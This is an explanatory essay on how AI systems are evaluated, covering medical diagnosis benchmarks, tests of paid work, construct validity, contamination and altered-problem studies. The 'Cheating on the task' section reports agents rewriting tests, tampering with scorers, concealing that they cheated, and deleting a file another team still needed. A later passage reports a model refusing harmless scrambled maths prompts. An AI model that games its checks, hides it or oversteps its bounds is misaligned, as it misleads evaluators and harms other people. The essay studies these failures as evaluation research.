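A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Most medical benchmarks provide the whole case file at once, and *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) warns that this can hide faults such as settling on a diagnosis too early or ordering tests indiscriminately. The paper's alternative uses 304 difficult cases published in the New England Journal of Medicine. The physician or AI system gets a short summary and must ask for everything else. A second language model, called the gatekeeper, has the full file and reveals a finding only when specifically asked for it. The score covers the final diagnosis and the cost of the visits and tests.

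The same work introduced Microsoft's MAI-DxO, a scaffold that makes one base model play five physicians in turn. One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases and reorders it as evidence comes in. Another picks up to three tests per round, and a third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. The fourth watches costs, and the fifth checks the work, according to 凤凰网's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese news report.

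Science published an updated evaluation in October 2026. MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83 per cent of the difficult cases, while physicians correctly diagnosed 36 per cent with textbooks and online references and 22 per cent without them, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 per cent and physicians scored 47 per cent.

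Access to references raised the physicians' score by 14 points, which shows how much a baseline depends on working conditions. It also depends on who is tested. The physicians were generalists working alone, while patients like these normally go to specialists or to a team, and the study tested neither, as 凤凰网's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) points out. The 36 per cent therefore reflects how generalists do without colleagues on cases that a journal published because they were hard. The typical emergency cases make a fairer comparison, and the gap on those is 33 points instead of 47.

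One of the published cases shows what the scaffold adds. The patient had been falling for months and had weak legs, easy bruising, bleeding gums and loose teeth. Without the scaffold, GPT-5 focused on nerve disease, ordered a series of tests and ended with a vague explanation involving several causes. MAI-DxO linked the gums and teeth to an earlier stomach bypass and a diet with little fruit. It proposed scurvy and ordered a vitamin C test, which confirmed the diagnosis.

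The designers deserve part of the credit, because they wrote the instruction to look for findings that don't fit. 凤凰网 also reports that much of the system's improvement came from better base models, and that the scaffold added to it. The system got its best results with GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and OpenAI has since released stronger models. A newer base model might look for such findings without being told to. Running one in a bare scaffold on the same cases would test this.

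### A more critical verdict

A 2026 study in JAMA Network Open by Arya Rao and colleagues seems to contradict all this. They tested 21 general-purpose models on 29 published cases, revealing each case in stages, from age, sex and symptoms to laboratory results. Given the full information, every model named the right final diagnosis more than 90 per cent of the time. But every model failed more than 80 per cent of the time to produce an appropriate differential diagnosis, the list of possible diseases that a physician draws up early and then tries to narrow. According to *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, the hospital group Mass General Brigham's account of the study, the models are not ready for unsupervised use.

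The age of the models does not explain the disagreement. Rao's group tested GPT-5 and Grok 4, both newer than o1, and these two got the best overall score, 78 per cent on a scale that penalises weakness at any one stage.

Brodeur and colleagues passed a list of five diseases if it included the right one, whereas Rao's group judged whether the list was appropriate. A list can include the right disease but omit others that a careful physician would want to rule out. The closest measure in Brodeur's study is the count of dangerous diseases, on which o1-preview had no significant lead over physicians either.

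They also compared the models with different standards. Mass General Brigham reports no physician scores on the same 29 cases, so a failure rate of 80 per cent might be far worse than a physician's or about the same. Experienced physicians can also fall short of a strict standard. In Brodeur's experiment, they missed full marks on 52 of their 80 write-ups. Medical students graded for Rao's group, whereas Brodeur's graders were senior physicians who could not tell whose list they were reading.

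The two studies agree on naming the disease but differ on whether the models handle the start of a case well. On that question, each study lacks something that the other has. Rao's group found poor early lists of possible diagnoses but good final answers, as one would expect from a system that recognises a complete picture but cannot lay out the alternatives while the picture is incomplete. Showing that this pattern is peculiar to the models would require comparing them with physicians who went through the same stages and were assessed by the same graders.

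### Two tests of paid work

For other professions, two tests from 2025 differed widely on how much paid work AI could do. OpenAI's GDPval covers 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and mechanical engineers. Experienced professionals wrote the tasks from their own work and supplied the files each task required. Other members of the same occupation then compared the model's product with a professional's without knowing which was which. In the first results, from September 2025, graders judged the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, to be as good as the professional's or better in just under half of the comparisons. By December 2025, OpenAI reported about 71 per cent for GPT-5.2.

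The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released the Remote Labor Index a month after GDPval came out. It consists of 240 real freelance projects, each with the client's brief, the files and the work the freelancer delivered. Evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent at the time, Manus, met that standard on 2.5 per cent of the projects.

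Both sets of scores are at least a year old and are weak evidence of what current agents can do. The gap between them is still informative because both come from the same generation of models. Most GDPval tasks end in a document, a spreadsheet or a set of slides. Many of the freelance projects require animation, architectural drawings, 3D models or games, so the agent has to produce unusual file types and check whether they look right. The freelance projects also took people longer, averaging nearly 30 hours compared with about seven for the GDPval tasks.

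Long projects are hard to pass because errors accumulate. If a project has 20 parts that all have to be right, an agent that gets each part right 90 per cent of the time will complete the whole project about 12 per cent of the time (0.9^20). A grader comparing two reports may still prefer the one with a weak paragraph, but a client cannot use a building plan with one wall in the wrong place. An agent with the same skill at each step in both tests could therefore look nearly professional in GDPval and nearly useless in the Remote Labor Index.

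### From a score to an ability

A score measures the ability it is named after only if it has construct validity. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, complains that researchers tend to report a high score on a mathematics benchmark as if it were mathematical ability. The people who rely on a model care whether it can do mathematics, not how it scores on the benchmark. The American professional standards for educational and psychological testing list five kinds of evidence that can connect a score to an ability. The table applies them to a test of medical diagnosis.

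| Source of evidence | What to ask of a test of diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Content | Do the cases cover what physicians face, including ordinary patients and missing information? |
| Response processes | Do test-takers reach their answers by diagnosing, or in some other way, such as remembering the case? |
| Internal structure | Do items that should draw on the same ability go right and wrong together? |
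| Relations to other variables | Do high scorers also do well at related work, such as choosing tests? |
| Consequences | What happens to patients when hospitals act on the scores? |

The emergency study provides good evidence on content because it used real notes on randomly chosen patients. Both that study and MAI-DxO's accuracy score provide almost no evidence on response processes, because a final diagnosis does not show how much each new finding changed the test-taker's mind. Script concordance tests try to measure that change.

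García-Hidalgo and Campos Pavón (2026) tested whether a model's examination score can be interpreted in the same way as a person's. Spain holds parallel multiple-choice examinations for graduates who want specialty training in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy. The researchers gave 839 questions from the January 2026 examinations to GPT-5.2 and three Claude 4.5 models, testing 12 combinations of model, settings and prompt. The best combination answered 94.8 per cent correctly.

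They then compared which questions were hard for people and which were hard for the models. They ranked the questions by the proportion of candidates who answered correctly, and again by the proportion of configurations that did. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.40, where 1 would mean identical orders and 0 would mean unrelated ones.

The correlation falls short of 1 partly because all 12 configurations answered about four fifths of the questions correctly, and questions that every configuration gets right cannot be ranked by difficulty. The researchers therefore simulated models that resembled the candidates in every way except that they were uniformly better. The simulation produced a correlation of 0.63, well above 0.40. This suggests that the real models are not just stronger versions of the candidates, but partly struggle with different questions. Questions with images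 were one weakness, even when the models could see the image.

Simple tricks do not explain the scores either, because a program that chose answers from surface features alone got 34 per cent, no better than always picking the longest option. The figure of 0.40 does not prove shallow matching. The candidates are recent graduates, and the physics studies suggest that experts and beginners find different things hard. A comparison with experienced specialists would show whether the models resemble experts where they differ from the graduates, or differ from both groups.

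### Testing a web of predictions

A single correlation between an agent's results and how difficult people find the tasks is one part of what the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl in 1955 called a nomological network, a set of predictions about how a measure of one ability should relate to measures of others. On their account, the network gives the ability its meaning, and researchers validate a test by checking whether its scores relate to other scores as predicted. Freiesleben (2026) argues in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* that claims about language models' abilities should rest on this kind of evidence.

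Freiesleben prefers this account to two others. The psychologist Denny Borsboom holds that a test is valid only if the ability exists in the test-taker and causes the score. Freiesleben thinks this standard is too demanding for now, because researchers have found mechanisms inside models only for fairly narrow behaviours, such as addition, and not for reasoning in general. Samuel Messick and Michael Kane instead judge validity by whether the evidence justifies a particular interpretation and use of the scores. Their approach avoids the question of what exists inside a model, but Freiesleben thinks it leaves "reasoning" too vague to guide test design.

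A network for reasoning would start from an established theory of human abilities. In one such theory, reasoning is a broad ability used in narrower tasks, such as continuing a number sequence or judging whether a conclusion follows from its premises, and it correlates in known ways with memory and processing speed. A benchmark containing only number sequences would leave out most of this, which psychologists call construct underrepresentation. For medical diagnosis, the network might include the prediction that models with high scores also choose informative tests and give consistent answers when someone rewords the case. If diagnostic scores instead correlated most strongly with the ability to recite published case reports, "diagnostic reasoning" would be the wrong name for what the test measures.

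This approach is easier with models than with people, because a model can take any number of tests, while psychologists struggle to get the same volunteers to sit dozens. But the structure of human abilities may not apply to models. Freiesleben accepts this and would still start with that structure, since anyone who hears that a model can "reason" will understand the word in its human sense.

Larger models do better on almost every benchmark, so scores on any two tests tend to correlate whether or not the tests share an ability. Kearns found that statistical methods designed for people, who do not vary in this way, extract a "general ability" from benchmark results that is mostly a stand-in for model size. A prediction that all scores will correlate positively is therefore too easy to confirm. A useful network has to predict which correlations will be weak, or which will remain after accounting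 for model size. Kearns built a statistical model that separates size from ability, and it predicted scores on new tasks better than a method based on size and benchmark results alone.

### Answers already in the training data

A benchmark is contaminated when its questions or answers were in the model's training data. This is a risk with published hospital cases, and Brodeur and colleagues checked for it. The training data of o1-preview ended in October 2023, so it could not have included cases that the New England Journal of Medicine published later. The model's list of possible diagnoses included the right one for 79.8 per cent of the earlier cases and 73.5 per cent of the later ones, a difference that was not statistically significant.

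This is somewhat reassuring, but the percentages imply that only 34 of the 143 cases were later ones. With so few, the results are compatible with either no drop or a true drop of around 20 points. The six cases on which o1-preview scored 97 per cent give stronger protection, because their owners have never released them so that nobody can memorise them, but six is a very small sample.

The Spanish examinations avoid the problem because candidates sat them in January 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic had released the models in the study. The models could still have trained on past papers, and examiners return to the same topics every year. So although the models could not have memorised these questions, it is unclear how much they relied on memory of similar ones from earlier years. Human candidates also practise on past papers, but on far fewer.

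### Cheating on the task

Agents can also change their surroundings to get a good result without having the ability being measured. An agent that must make a program pass its tests can repair the program or alter the tests. Researchers call altering the tests reward hacking, and it is a failure of response processes.

The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It runs each model through 25 scenarios and reports the share of runs in which the agent cheated. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) explains that an agent counts as cheating if it tampers with the scorer, reaches a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one run, an agent that was supposed to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was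 still using.

Cheating rates vary widely between models. Gray Swan reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports 4.1 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9 per cent for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. A high score from Gemini 3.8 Flash on a task with a weak scorer therefore needs much closer inspection than the same score from GPT-6.2 Astra. Gray Swan chose scenarios that allow cheating, so these figures do not show how often the models cheat in everyday use or on other benchmarks.

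Cheating can raise a benchmark score substantially. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) examined how 22 models had passed a set of computer security exercises. The average pass rate was 41.5 per cent, but it fell to 26.1 per cent when he excluded passes that involved cheating. Researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models often did not acknowledge cheating, so asking the models afterwards would not have been enough to detect it.

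In the medical comparisons, too, an agent with web access could search for a published case's odd combination of symptoms and find the article that gives the answer. A grader who saw only the diagnosis could not tell that this had happened. Researchers who use published cases need to block web access or read the complete record of the run before they treat the score as a measure of diagnosis.

### When the result is enough

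Many users could reply that they don't mind how an agent reaches a correct answer, just as a patient who gets the right diagnosis doesn't mind how the physician or machine arrived at it. Medicine often uses treatments without knowing how they work. Physicians prescribed aspirin for some 70 years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain. The argument is stronger in mathematics, because a computer-checked proof, including an AI proof of a famous open problem, is correct however it was found.

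The reply is sound when users can check the result themselves or have good evidence about cases just like their own. In medicine, a trial can provide such evidence without any theory of how the system reasons. EconoTimes reports that Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with those physicians make independently.

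Unlike a proof, a diagnosis is often something physicians cannot check until later, when it may be too late to help the patient. A track record also covers only the kinds of patients included in it. The emergency study drew on admitted patients at one Boston hospital over two weeks, and its results could be quite different for children, surgical patients or patients with a new disease.

Even a user who cares only about results needs to know more than average accuracy. Narang quotes Rodman's view that the most obvious use for these models is to catch physicians' errors before they happen. Suppose that a physician and a model are each right in 70 per cent of cases. If they are wrong in different cases, every disagreement is a reason to review the case, but if they are wrong in the same cases, the model will never catch an error. Their accuracy is the same in both situations. The difference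 is in which cases each gets wrong, and that depends on how each works.

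## Changing the problem while keeping its logic

A system's response to a small change in a case can show how it reached its answers, which accuracy on a fixed set of cases does not. Suppose a child weighs 20 kilograms and needs 15 milligrams of a drug per kilogram, for a dose of 300 milligrams. A tester can alter this problem in three ways.

| Alteration | Example | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
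| Changed surface | The child has another name and the sentences come in another order | 300 mg |
| Irrelevant fact | The text adds that her healthy brother weighs 30 kilograms | 300 mg |
| Changed rule | The hospital allows no single dose above 250 milligrams | 250 mg |

A model that works out the dose should get all three right, while one that matches the text to a similar problem may fail when the wording changes, use the brother's weight, or prescribe 300 milligrams despite the limit. Researchers have run tests of all three kinds since 2023, and much of the dispute over whether language models reason has been about how to interpret the results.

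### Arithmetic in base nine

Nearly all the sums in a language model's training text are in base ten, where a column carries over when it reaches ten. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) tested models on two-digit sums in other bases. In base nine a column carries over at nine, so 27 + 15 makes 43 instead of 42. The procedure is otherwise the same, so a model that has learned it should be able to follow it in either base.

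This was one of 11 tasks with changed rules. In another, the models judged whether the opening moves of a chess game were legal after the knights and bishops had swapped places. In a third, they worked with an invented programming language identical to Python except that it numbered list items from one instead of zero.

A model might fail these tasks because it misunderstood the new rule, so Wu and colleagues added an easier check for each task, such as asking which number follows 18 in base nine (20). GPT-4 usually passed the checks but still did much worse under the new rules than under the familiar ones. So did GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM 2, all in their 2023 versions. In arithmetic, accuracy sometimes fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero.

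The pattern of errors is more informative than their number. The models did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to ten but rare. A general procedure for carrying would work equally well in base 8 and base 9, so familiarity must have helped. But the models beat chance on most of the altered tasks, and models that did well under the usual rules tended to do well under the new ones. Wu and colleagues concluded that reasoning and reciting can coexist in one model.

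The researchers did not test people. They suspected that people in a hurry would also do worse on altered problems, such as 38 + 46 in base nine, but could manage with enough time to think and revise. The models had little chance to revise because they wrote at most a short series of steps, whereas later reasoning models can write many thousands of words before they answer.

### Five small kiwis

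The best-known test with altered problems uses school arithmetic. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) took 100 word problems from GSM8K, a popular benchmark, and made 50 versions of each with new names and numbers but the same steps to the answer. Most of the 25 models did worse on the new versions than on the originals, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names.

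A second experiment added a fact that did not affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, because the smaller kiwis still count. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five and answered 185. Every model lost accuracy on problems like this. Accuracy fell most for Phi-3-mini, by over 65 per cent, and fell considerably even for o1-preview, then among the strongest models available. Showing the models eight worked solutions to the same question, without the irrelevant fact, helped some but not others.

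Mirzadeh and colleagues proposed that the models could not do genuine logical reasoning and instead copied steps from their training data. They granted that the models could match fairly abstract reasoning steps, but held that this falls short of formal reasoning. By that standard, the physicists who sorted problems by conservation of energy may not have been reasoning formally either.

The evidence from names and numbers has since weakened. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated that experiment with 20 of the same models, all fairly small and available for anyone to download. They pointed out that 50 versions of one question are not 50 independent pieces of evidence, because a question that is hard for a model will probably be hard in most of its versions. Once their analysis allowed each question its own level of difficulty,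 the alteration had a statistically significant effect on only eight of the 20 models.

The altered problems also contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had written that the range did not increase significantly. Controlling for the larger numbers removed the effect in four of the eight models. Microsoft's phi-2, one of the eight, did not lose significant accuracy on the new versions when it could write a short program and have a computer do the arithmetic, which suggests that its errors came from arithmetic rather than from choosing the wrong calculation. For two other models, Długosz and colleagues found no explanation except patterns learned in training.

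A drop that is not statistically significant may still be real, because a small drop is hard to detect with only 100 original questions. In the 2024 results, 21 of the 25 models scored better on the originals than on a typical set of altered versions. But all the models answered the same 100 questions, so a slight difference in difficulty between the originals and the altered versions would have shifted all their scores in the same direction.

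Długosz and colleagues did not repeat the kiwi experiment, where the drops were much larger. That experiment remains good evidence about the models of 2024. Its weakness is that some pupils would probably subtract the five kiwis too, because they learn that every number in a school problem is there for a reason. Mirzadeh and colleagues wrote that a pupil who understood mathematics would not be confused even by changed names, but they report no test of pupils.

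### Scrambled competition problems

Stronger models depend much less on how a problem looks. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) disguised problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students, in 13 ways. Some disguises reversed the word order, wrote the text in a zigzag across a grid, or wove two problems together word by word and asked for the answer to one. Another swapped words for their opposites, with a note that "most" now meant "least". The prompt explained how to undo the disguise wherever this was not obvious, and the answer never changed.

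Averaged over the 13 disguises, accuracy fell by 3 per cent for GPT-5.4, 8 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 52 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Claude's accuracy fell so far mainly because it refused to process many of the prompts. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters flagged scrambled text as an attempt to smuggle in forbidden instructions. The accuracy figures alone therefore don't show that Claude was worse than the other two at reasoning about unfamiliar text. All three companies have since released stronger models.

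Smaller open models did badly, with average drops of 53 per cent for Nemotron-7B and 47 per cent for Qwen3-30B. They coped fairly well when the disguise replaced whole words but failed when it broke words into letters. Language models process text in tokens, which are usually chunks of several letters, so scattered letters are hard for them to read. Even Gemini's score on the 2024 problems fell from 99 per cent when the text snaked across the grid in rows to 65 per cent when it ran in columns. A model that can't decode the page never reaches the mathematics, so its failure is little evidence of how it would have solved the problem.

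GPT-5.4's small drop shows that it can solve such problems without the familiar wording, but does not rule out memory. Both competitions were over before the test, and their problems are online. A model that undoes the disguise recovers the original problem and may recognise it. Changing the numbers or the rule would remove this possibility.

### When the right option is missing

Researchers can remove the familiar answer from a medical exam question without changing the patient's case. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took 100 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a standard medical benchmark, and replaced the correct option ("Reassurance", in one question) with "None of the other answers". A clinician then checked whether the new option was correct in each question, leaving 68 questions.

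All six models did worse on the altered questions. DeepSeek-R1 went from 63 correct answers to 57, o3-mini from 65 to 54, and Llama 3.3 70B from 55 to 29. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o each lost between 18 and 25. (The article's text and table disagree about which of these three had which loss.) The two models that lost least, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, were the ones with special training in step-by-step reasoning. All six models date from early 2025 or before, so these results are weak evidence about current models.

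Bedi and colleagues are only partly right to argue that a model that reasons should do equally well on both versions because the clinical reasoning is the same. A candidate can answer the original question by choosing the option that looks best, even if she isn't sure of it, but on the altered one she has to be confident enough to reject all the other options. A physician who expected "Reassurance" and couldn't find it might well wonder what she had missed and settle for the next best option.

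Some drop is therefore compatible with sound medical reasoning. Llama's loss of 26 questions out of 68 seems too large to explain this way, but DeepSeek-R1's loss of six may not be. The researchers did not give the questions to physicians, so neither loss can be compared with physicians' results.

### One drop, two patterns of answers

An overall drop in accuracy also doesn't show which answers changed. Suppose two models each get 80 of 100 medical questions right, then 60 after a tester alters the questions. Their answers to individual questions could still differ greatly.

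| Result on each question | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right before and after | 60 | 48 |
| Right before, wrong after | 20 | 32 |
| Wrong before, right after | 0 | 12 |
| Wrong before and after | 20 | 8 |

After the change, Model A got 20 questions wrong that it had previously got right, and it corrected none of its earlier mistakes. The tester can look for what those 20 have in common. Perhaps each involves a drug that is normally safe but unsafe for the patient described. The model would then have a specific weakness, which is little evidence about how it handles the other 80 questions.

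Model B went from right to wrong or from wrong to right on 44 questions. It got 60 per cent of the altered questions right whether it had answered the original correctly (48 of 80) or not (12 of 20). This is odd, because questions that are hard in one version are usually hard in the other. The model may often be guessing, or its answers may vary from one run to the next. The tester should also give it the original questions twice. If 15 answers go from right to wrong and 15 from wrong to right between those two runs, much of the change in the table is ordinary variation.

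Bedi and colleagues used McNemar's test, a standard test for paired answers like these. It ignores the questions on which nothing changed. If b answers went from right to wrong and c from wrong to right, the statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c)

For model A this is 20² / 20 = 20, and for model B it is 20² / 44, or about 9. Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 less than 5 per cent of the time, so neither drop is likely to be due to chance. Only the table, not the test, shows that the two models went wrong in different ways.

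The tester should then give the questions to physicians, with no physician seeing both versions of the same question. If the physicians average 85 on the originals and 84 on the altered questions, the alteration makes the questions barely harder for people who know medicine, and 19 points of the models' 20-point drop need another explanation. If the physicians drop from 85 to 68, each model has lost only three points more than they did. An expert reasoner would then be about as likely as a shallow matcher to lose 20 points, so the likelihood ratio for such a drop would be close to 1.

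Which questions the physicians get wrong also matters. If they miss 15 of the 20 that model A missed, the alteration may have made those questions ambiguous, and the tester should reread them before attributing the errors to the model.

### Longer puzzles

Another way to alter a problem is to keep its rules and make it bigger. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) did this with four puzzles. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks need 31 moves and ten need 1,023. Another was River Crossing, in which actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present.

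The researchers, most of them at Apple, tested reasoning models from early 2025, including o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On each puzzle, accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain size. As the models approached that size, they wrote shorter reasoning traces, although the length limit allowed longer ones. Giving them the solution procedure for the Tower of Hanoi did not help.

Critics soon found faults, and the best-known reply is Lawsen's *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). Lawsen, who credits Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing, noted that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, so the models had scored zero for not solving unsolvable puzzles. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) gives the general rule that a boat for k people, where k is three or less, can take at most 2k − 1 pairs across.

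Lawsen also argued that the models ran out of tokens, or stopped early because they expected to. Listing the moves for 13 disks would take about 82,000 tokens, at about ten tokens a move, and the limit was 64,000. In someone else's replication, a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". When Lawsen asked several models for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, they nearly always wrote a correct one.

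The latest version of the Apple paper omits River Crossing with six or more pairs and the Tower of Hanoi with more than 12 disks. Shojaee and colleagues otherwise stand by their findings, and they have the better argument about space. The models began to fail at seven or eight disks, far below the limit, as Lawsen concedes. With eight disks, they typically made an illegal move around move 40 of 255. Stopping early to save space would explain an unfinished list of moves, but not putting a large disk on a small one. Most models also failed River Crossing with only three pairs, which takes 11 moves.

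Occasional random slips don't explain the errors well either. A model that slipped on one move in 40 would typically go wrong around move 40, but it would also finish a 31-move puzzle only 46 per cent of the time (0.975³¹). Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the 31-move puzzle almost every time. It also got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but fewer than 50 with 12, even though the procedure is the same. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy still collapsed when the researchers removed the randomness from its choice of words.

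Lawsen's experiment with programs is weaker evidence than it looks. It involved few trials, and programs for the Tower of Hanoi are common in programming courses, so a model could write one from memory. Shojaee and colleagues also tried to address the models' familiarity with the puzzle. They supplied the procedure for a second puzzle, Checker Jumping, which they thought was less familiar to the models, and supplying it again made no difference.

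The surviving finding is that a few models from early 2025, working without tools, could not reliably carry out a long procedure that they could describe or had been given. They also failed some short puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that Claude managed many more moves in the Tower of Hanoi than in River Crossing because larger River Crossing puzzles are rarer online. If so, its success depended on familiarity, as with the number bases in Wu's experiment, but the researchers could not inspect the training data to check.

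Later results count against the broader suggestion of a fundamental barrier to reasoning. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) contrasts it with the gold medals that reasoning models later won at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and with a famous open problem that an OpenAI model solved in May 2026. The Apple paper also has no human baseline. Few professionals could write out 255 moves without a mistake, and most would write a program instead. Shojaee and colleagues ruled out tools for the same reason that a teacher might ban software from a calculus exam. That makes sense for studying a base model alone, but it doesn't test what an agent can do with tools.

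### People make the same mistakes

Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave people and models the same altered problems. Each problem is a very short story with a gap and two possible endings. In one, the soup is on the stove, Ali turns on the stove, and the soup gets warmer or colder. In the paired story, the soup is on the table, so it should get colder whatever Ali does to the stove. Other stories involve bumping a table, pushing a wagon or turning around, and they fall into 11 categories.

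After excluding people who failed attention checks or rushed, the researchers had answers from 142 online participants. They also tested 46 models, 42 of them open. People chose the right ending 71 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected from guessing. DeepSeek-R1 got 90 per cent right and GPT-5.2 got 87. The best of the other open models, Gemma 4 31B, did about as well as people.

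Small changes to a problem led both people and models to make mistakes. Both nearly always knew that soup on the stove gets warmer when Ali turns the stove on, but both often answered wrongly when the soup was on the table. If Chicago is north of Ali and Ali turns around, Chicago is still north of Ali. People found this easier to see with a distant city than with a painting. They also did well when they had to work backwards. When told that Ali turned on the stove and the soup got colder, they correctly inferred that the soup was on the table, although many of them could not work out that soup on the table would get colder.

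A smaller model, Gemma 4 12B, gave the answers most similar to people's. Across categories and question formats, its preference for the right answer had a correlation of 0.89 with human accuracy. It was right only 61 per cent of the time. The strongest models resembled people less because they avoided mistakes that people made.

These mistakes were more than lapses of attention. In a second group of 70 people, the researchers repeated questions that participants had got wrong. People who had erred the first time were far more likely to err the second time than those who had not, and some participants wrote justifications for their wrong answers.

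It is less clear whether all of them were mistakes. When the coffee was on the table and Ali turned on the stove, 79 per cent of people said that the coffee would get colder, but fewer than 1 per cent said the same of stew. It would be very strange for a failure of reasoning to affect practically everyone for stew and only a fifth of people for coffee. It seems more likely that people assumed the storyteller had mentioned the stove for a reason, which was to heat the stew. The same assumption would lead a pupil to subtract Oliver's five small kiwis. Studdiford and Lupyan acknowledge that the stories are somewhat ambiguous, which is why they asked only which ending was more likely.

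To see what made the open models' answers human-like, they then examined attention heads, small components of a model that carry information from one part of the text to another. For each story, they wrote variants that changed the logic, such as "south" for "north", and variants that changed only the content, such as a mountain for the painting. They ran a model on the original story, replaced one head's activity with its activity on a variant, and measured how much the model's preference for the right answer shifted. They called a head abstraction-sensitive if changes of logic had more effect through it, and content-sensitive if changes of content did.

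Gemma 4 12B had both content-sensitive and abstraction-sensitive heads. The activity of the content-sensitive heads better predicted which stories people would get wrong. The researchers also switched heads off by setting their output to zero. When they switched off the most content-sensitive heads, the model's answers quickly became less like people's. Switching off abstraction-sensitive heads had less effect than switching off the same number of heads at random. The researchers repeated the analysis in 15 models and found similar results.

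Although the content-sensitive heads produced errors, switching them off reduced accuracy more than switching off the other heads did. Sensitivity to content is often useful in everyday life, where what happens to a bumped object depends a good deal on whether it is a glass or a phone.

The interventions are good evidence about these open models but much weaker evidence about people, despite the phrase "shared mechanisms" in the paper's subtitle, because the researchers could observe only people's answers. Language models learn from what people write, so they could pick up human patterns of error even if the human brain produces those errors by other means. Studdiford and Lupyan could not inspect GPT-5.2's internals either, so its higher score might come from more abstract reasoning or from better pattern matching.

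Their human data still undermine the common inference that a drop in performance after an irrelevant change is a sign of pattern matching rather than reasoning. Bedi and colleagues made this inference, and Mirzadeh and colleagues drew a similar conclusion, but by the same test most of the 142 participants would not be reasoning either. A drop is evidence against a model only when it is larger than the drop in people who are good at the task, or occurs on different problems from theirs.

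The study required no expertise, and a physician reading a chart will probably notice that a patient is not taking the drug in question more reliably than an online participant notices where the soup is. But surface features can mislead experts too, as they misled the physicists. A simple experiment still missing in medicine would be to give practising physicians the 68 questions from which Bedi and colleagues removed the right answer.

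## Testing whether a system that gets answers right has found the principle

Altering a problem can show that a system's answers do not depend on the wording. Showing that they depend on the right principle is harder, because a different rule may give the same answers on every problem in the test. Johannes Kepler could predict where planets would be because he had found that they move in ellipses, but the ellipses did not explain why planets move that way or how strongly the sun pulls on them, as Isaac Newton's law of gravitation later did. Similarly, an agent that passes every altered-problem test in its field may have learned a rule that predicts the right answers without learning the principle that explains them.

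### A network that learned orbits

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a neural network that can predict orbits, as Kepler could, has also learned the Newtonian laws that explain them. They simulated ten million solar systems and trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict each planet's next position from the earlier ones. The training data included no text. The network's predictions were almost perfect on solar systems outside its training data.

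They tested what it had learned with what they call an inductive bias probe. A learner's inductive bias is how it generalizes when a few examples fit several rules. Someone who sees the points (1, 1) and (2, 2) will probably expect (3, 3), although countless other curves pass through both.

The probe is easiest to follow in the simplest case they tried, which MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* compares to a frog on a row of lily pads. The frog starts on the first of five pads and calls out each move: right, left or stay. "Right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both leave it on the second pad. A network trained on these calls learns which calls can come next. The probe checks whether it also keeps track of the pad:

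1. Give each pad a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Train a copy of the network on 100 sequences of calls, each with the label of the pad where the frog ends up.
3. Ask the copy to label new sequences.
4. Repeat with other random labels, 100 times in all.

A network that tracks the pad will give the same label to sequences that end on the same pad, and often different labels to sequences that end on different pads. A network that labelled every sequence 1 would pass the first of these checks but fail the second. The transformer's favoured next call was always legal, yet it scored only 0.48 on the first check and 0.68 on the second, where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

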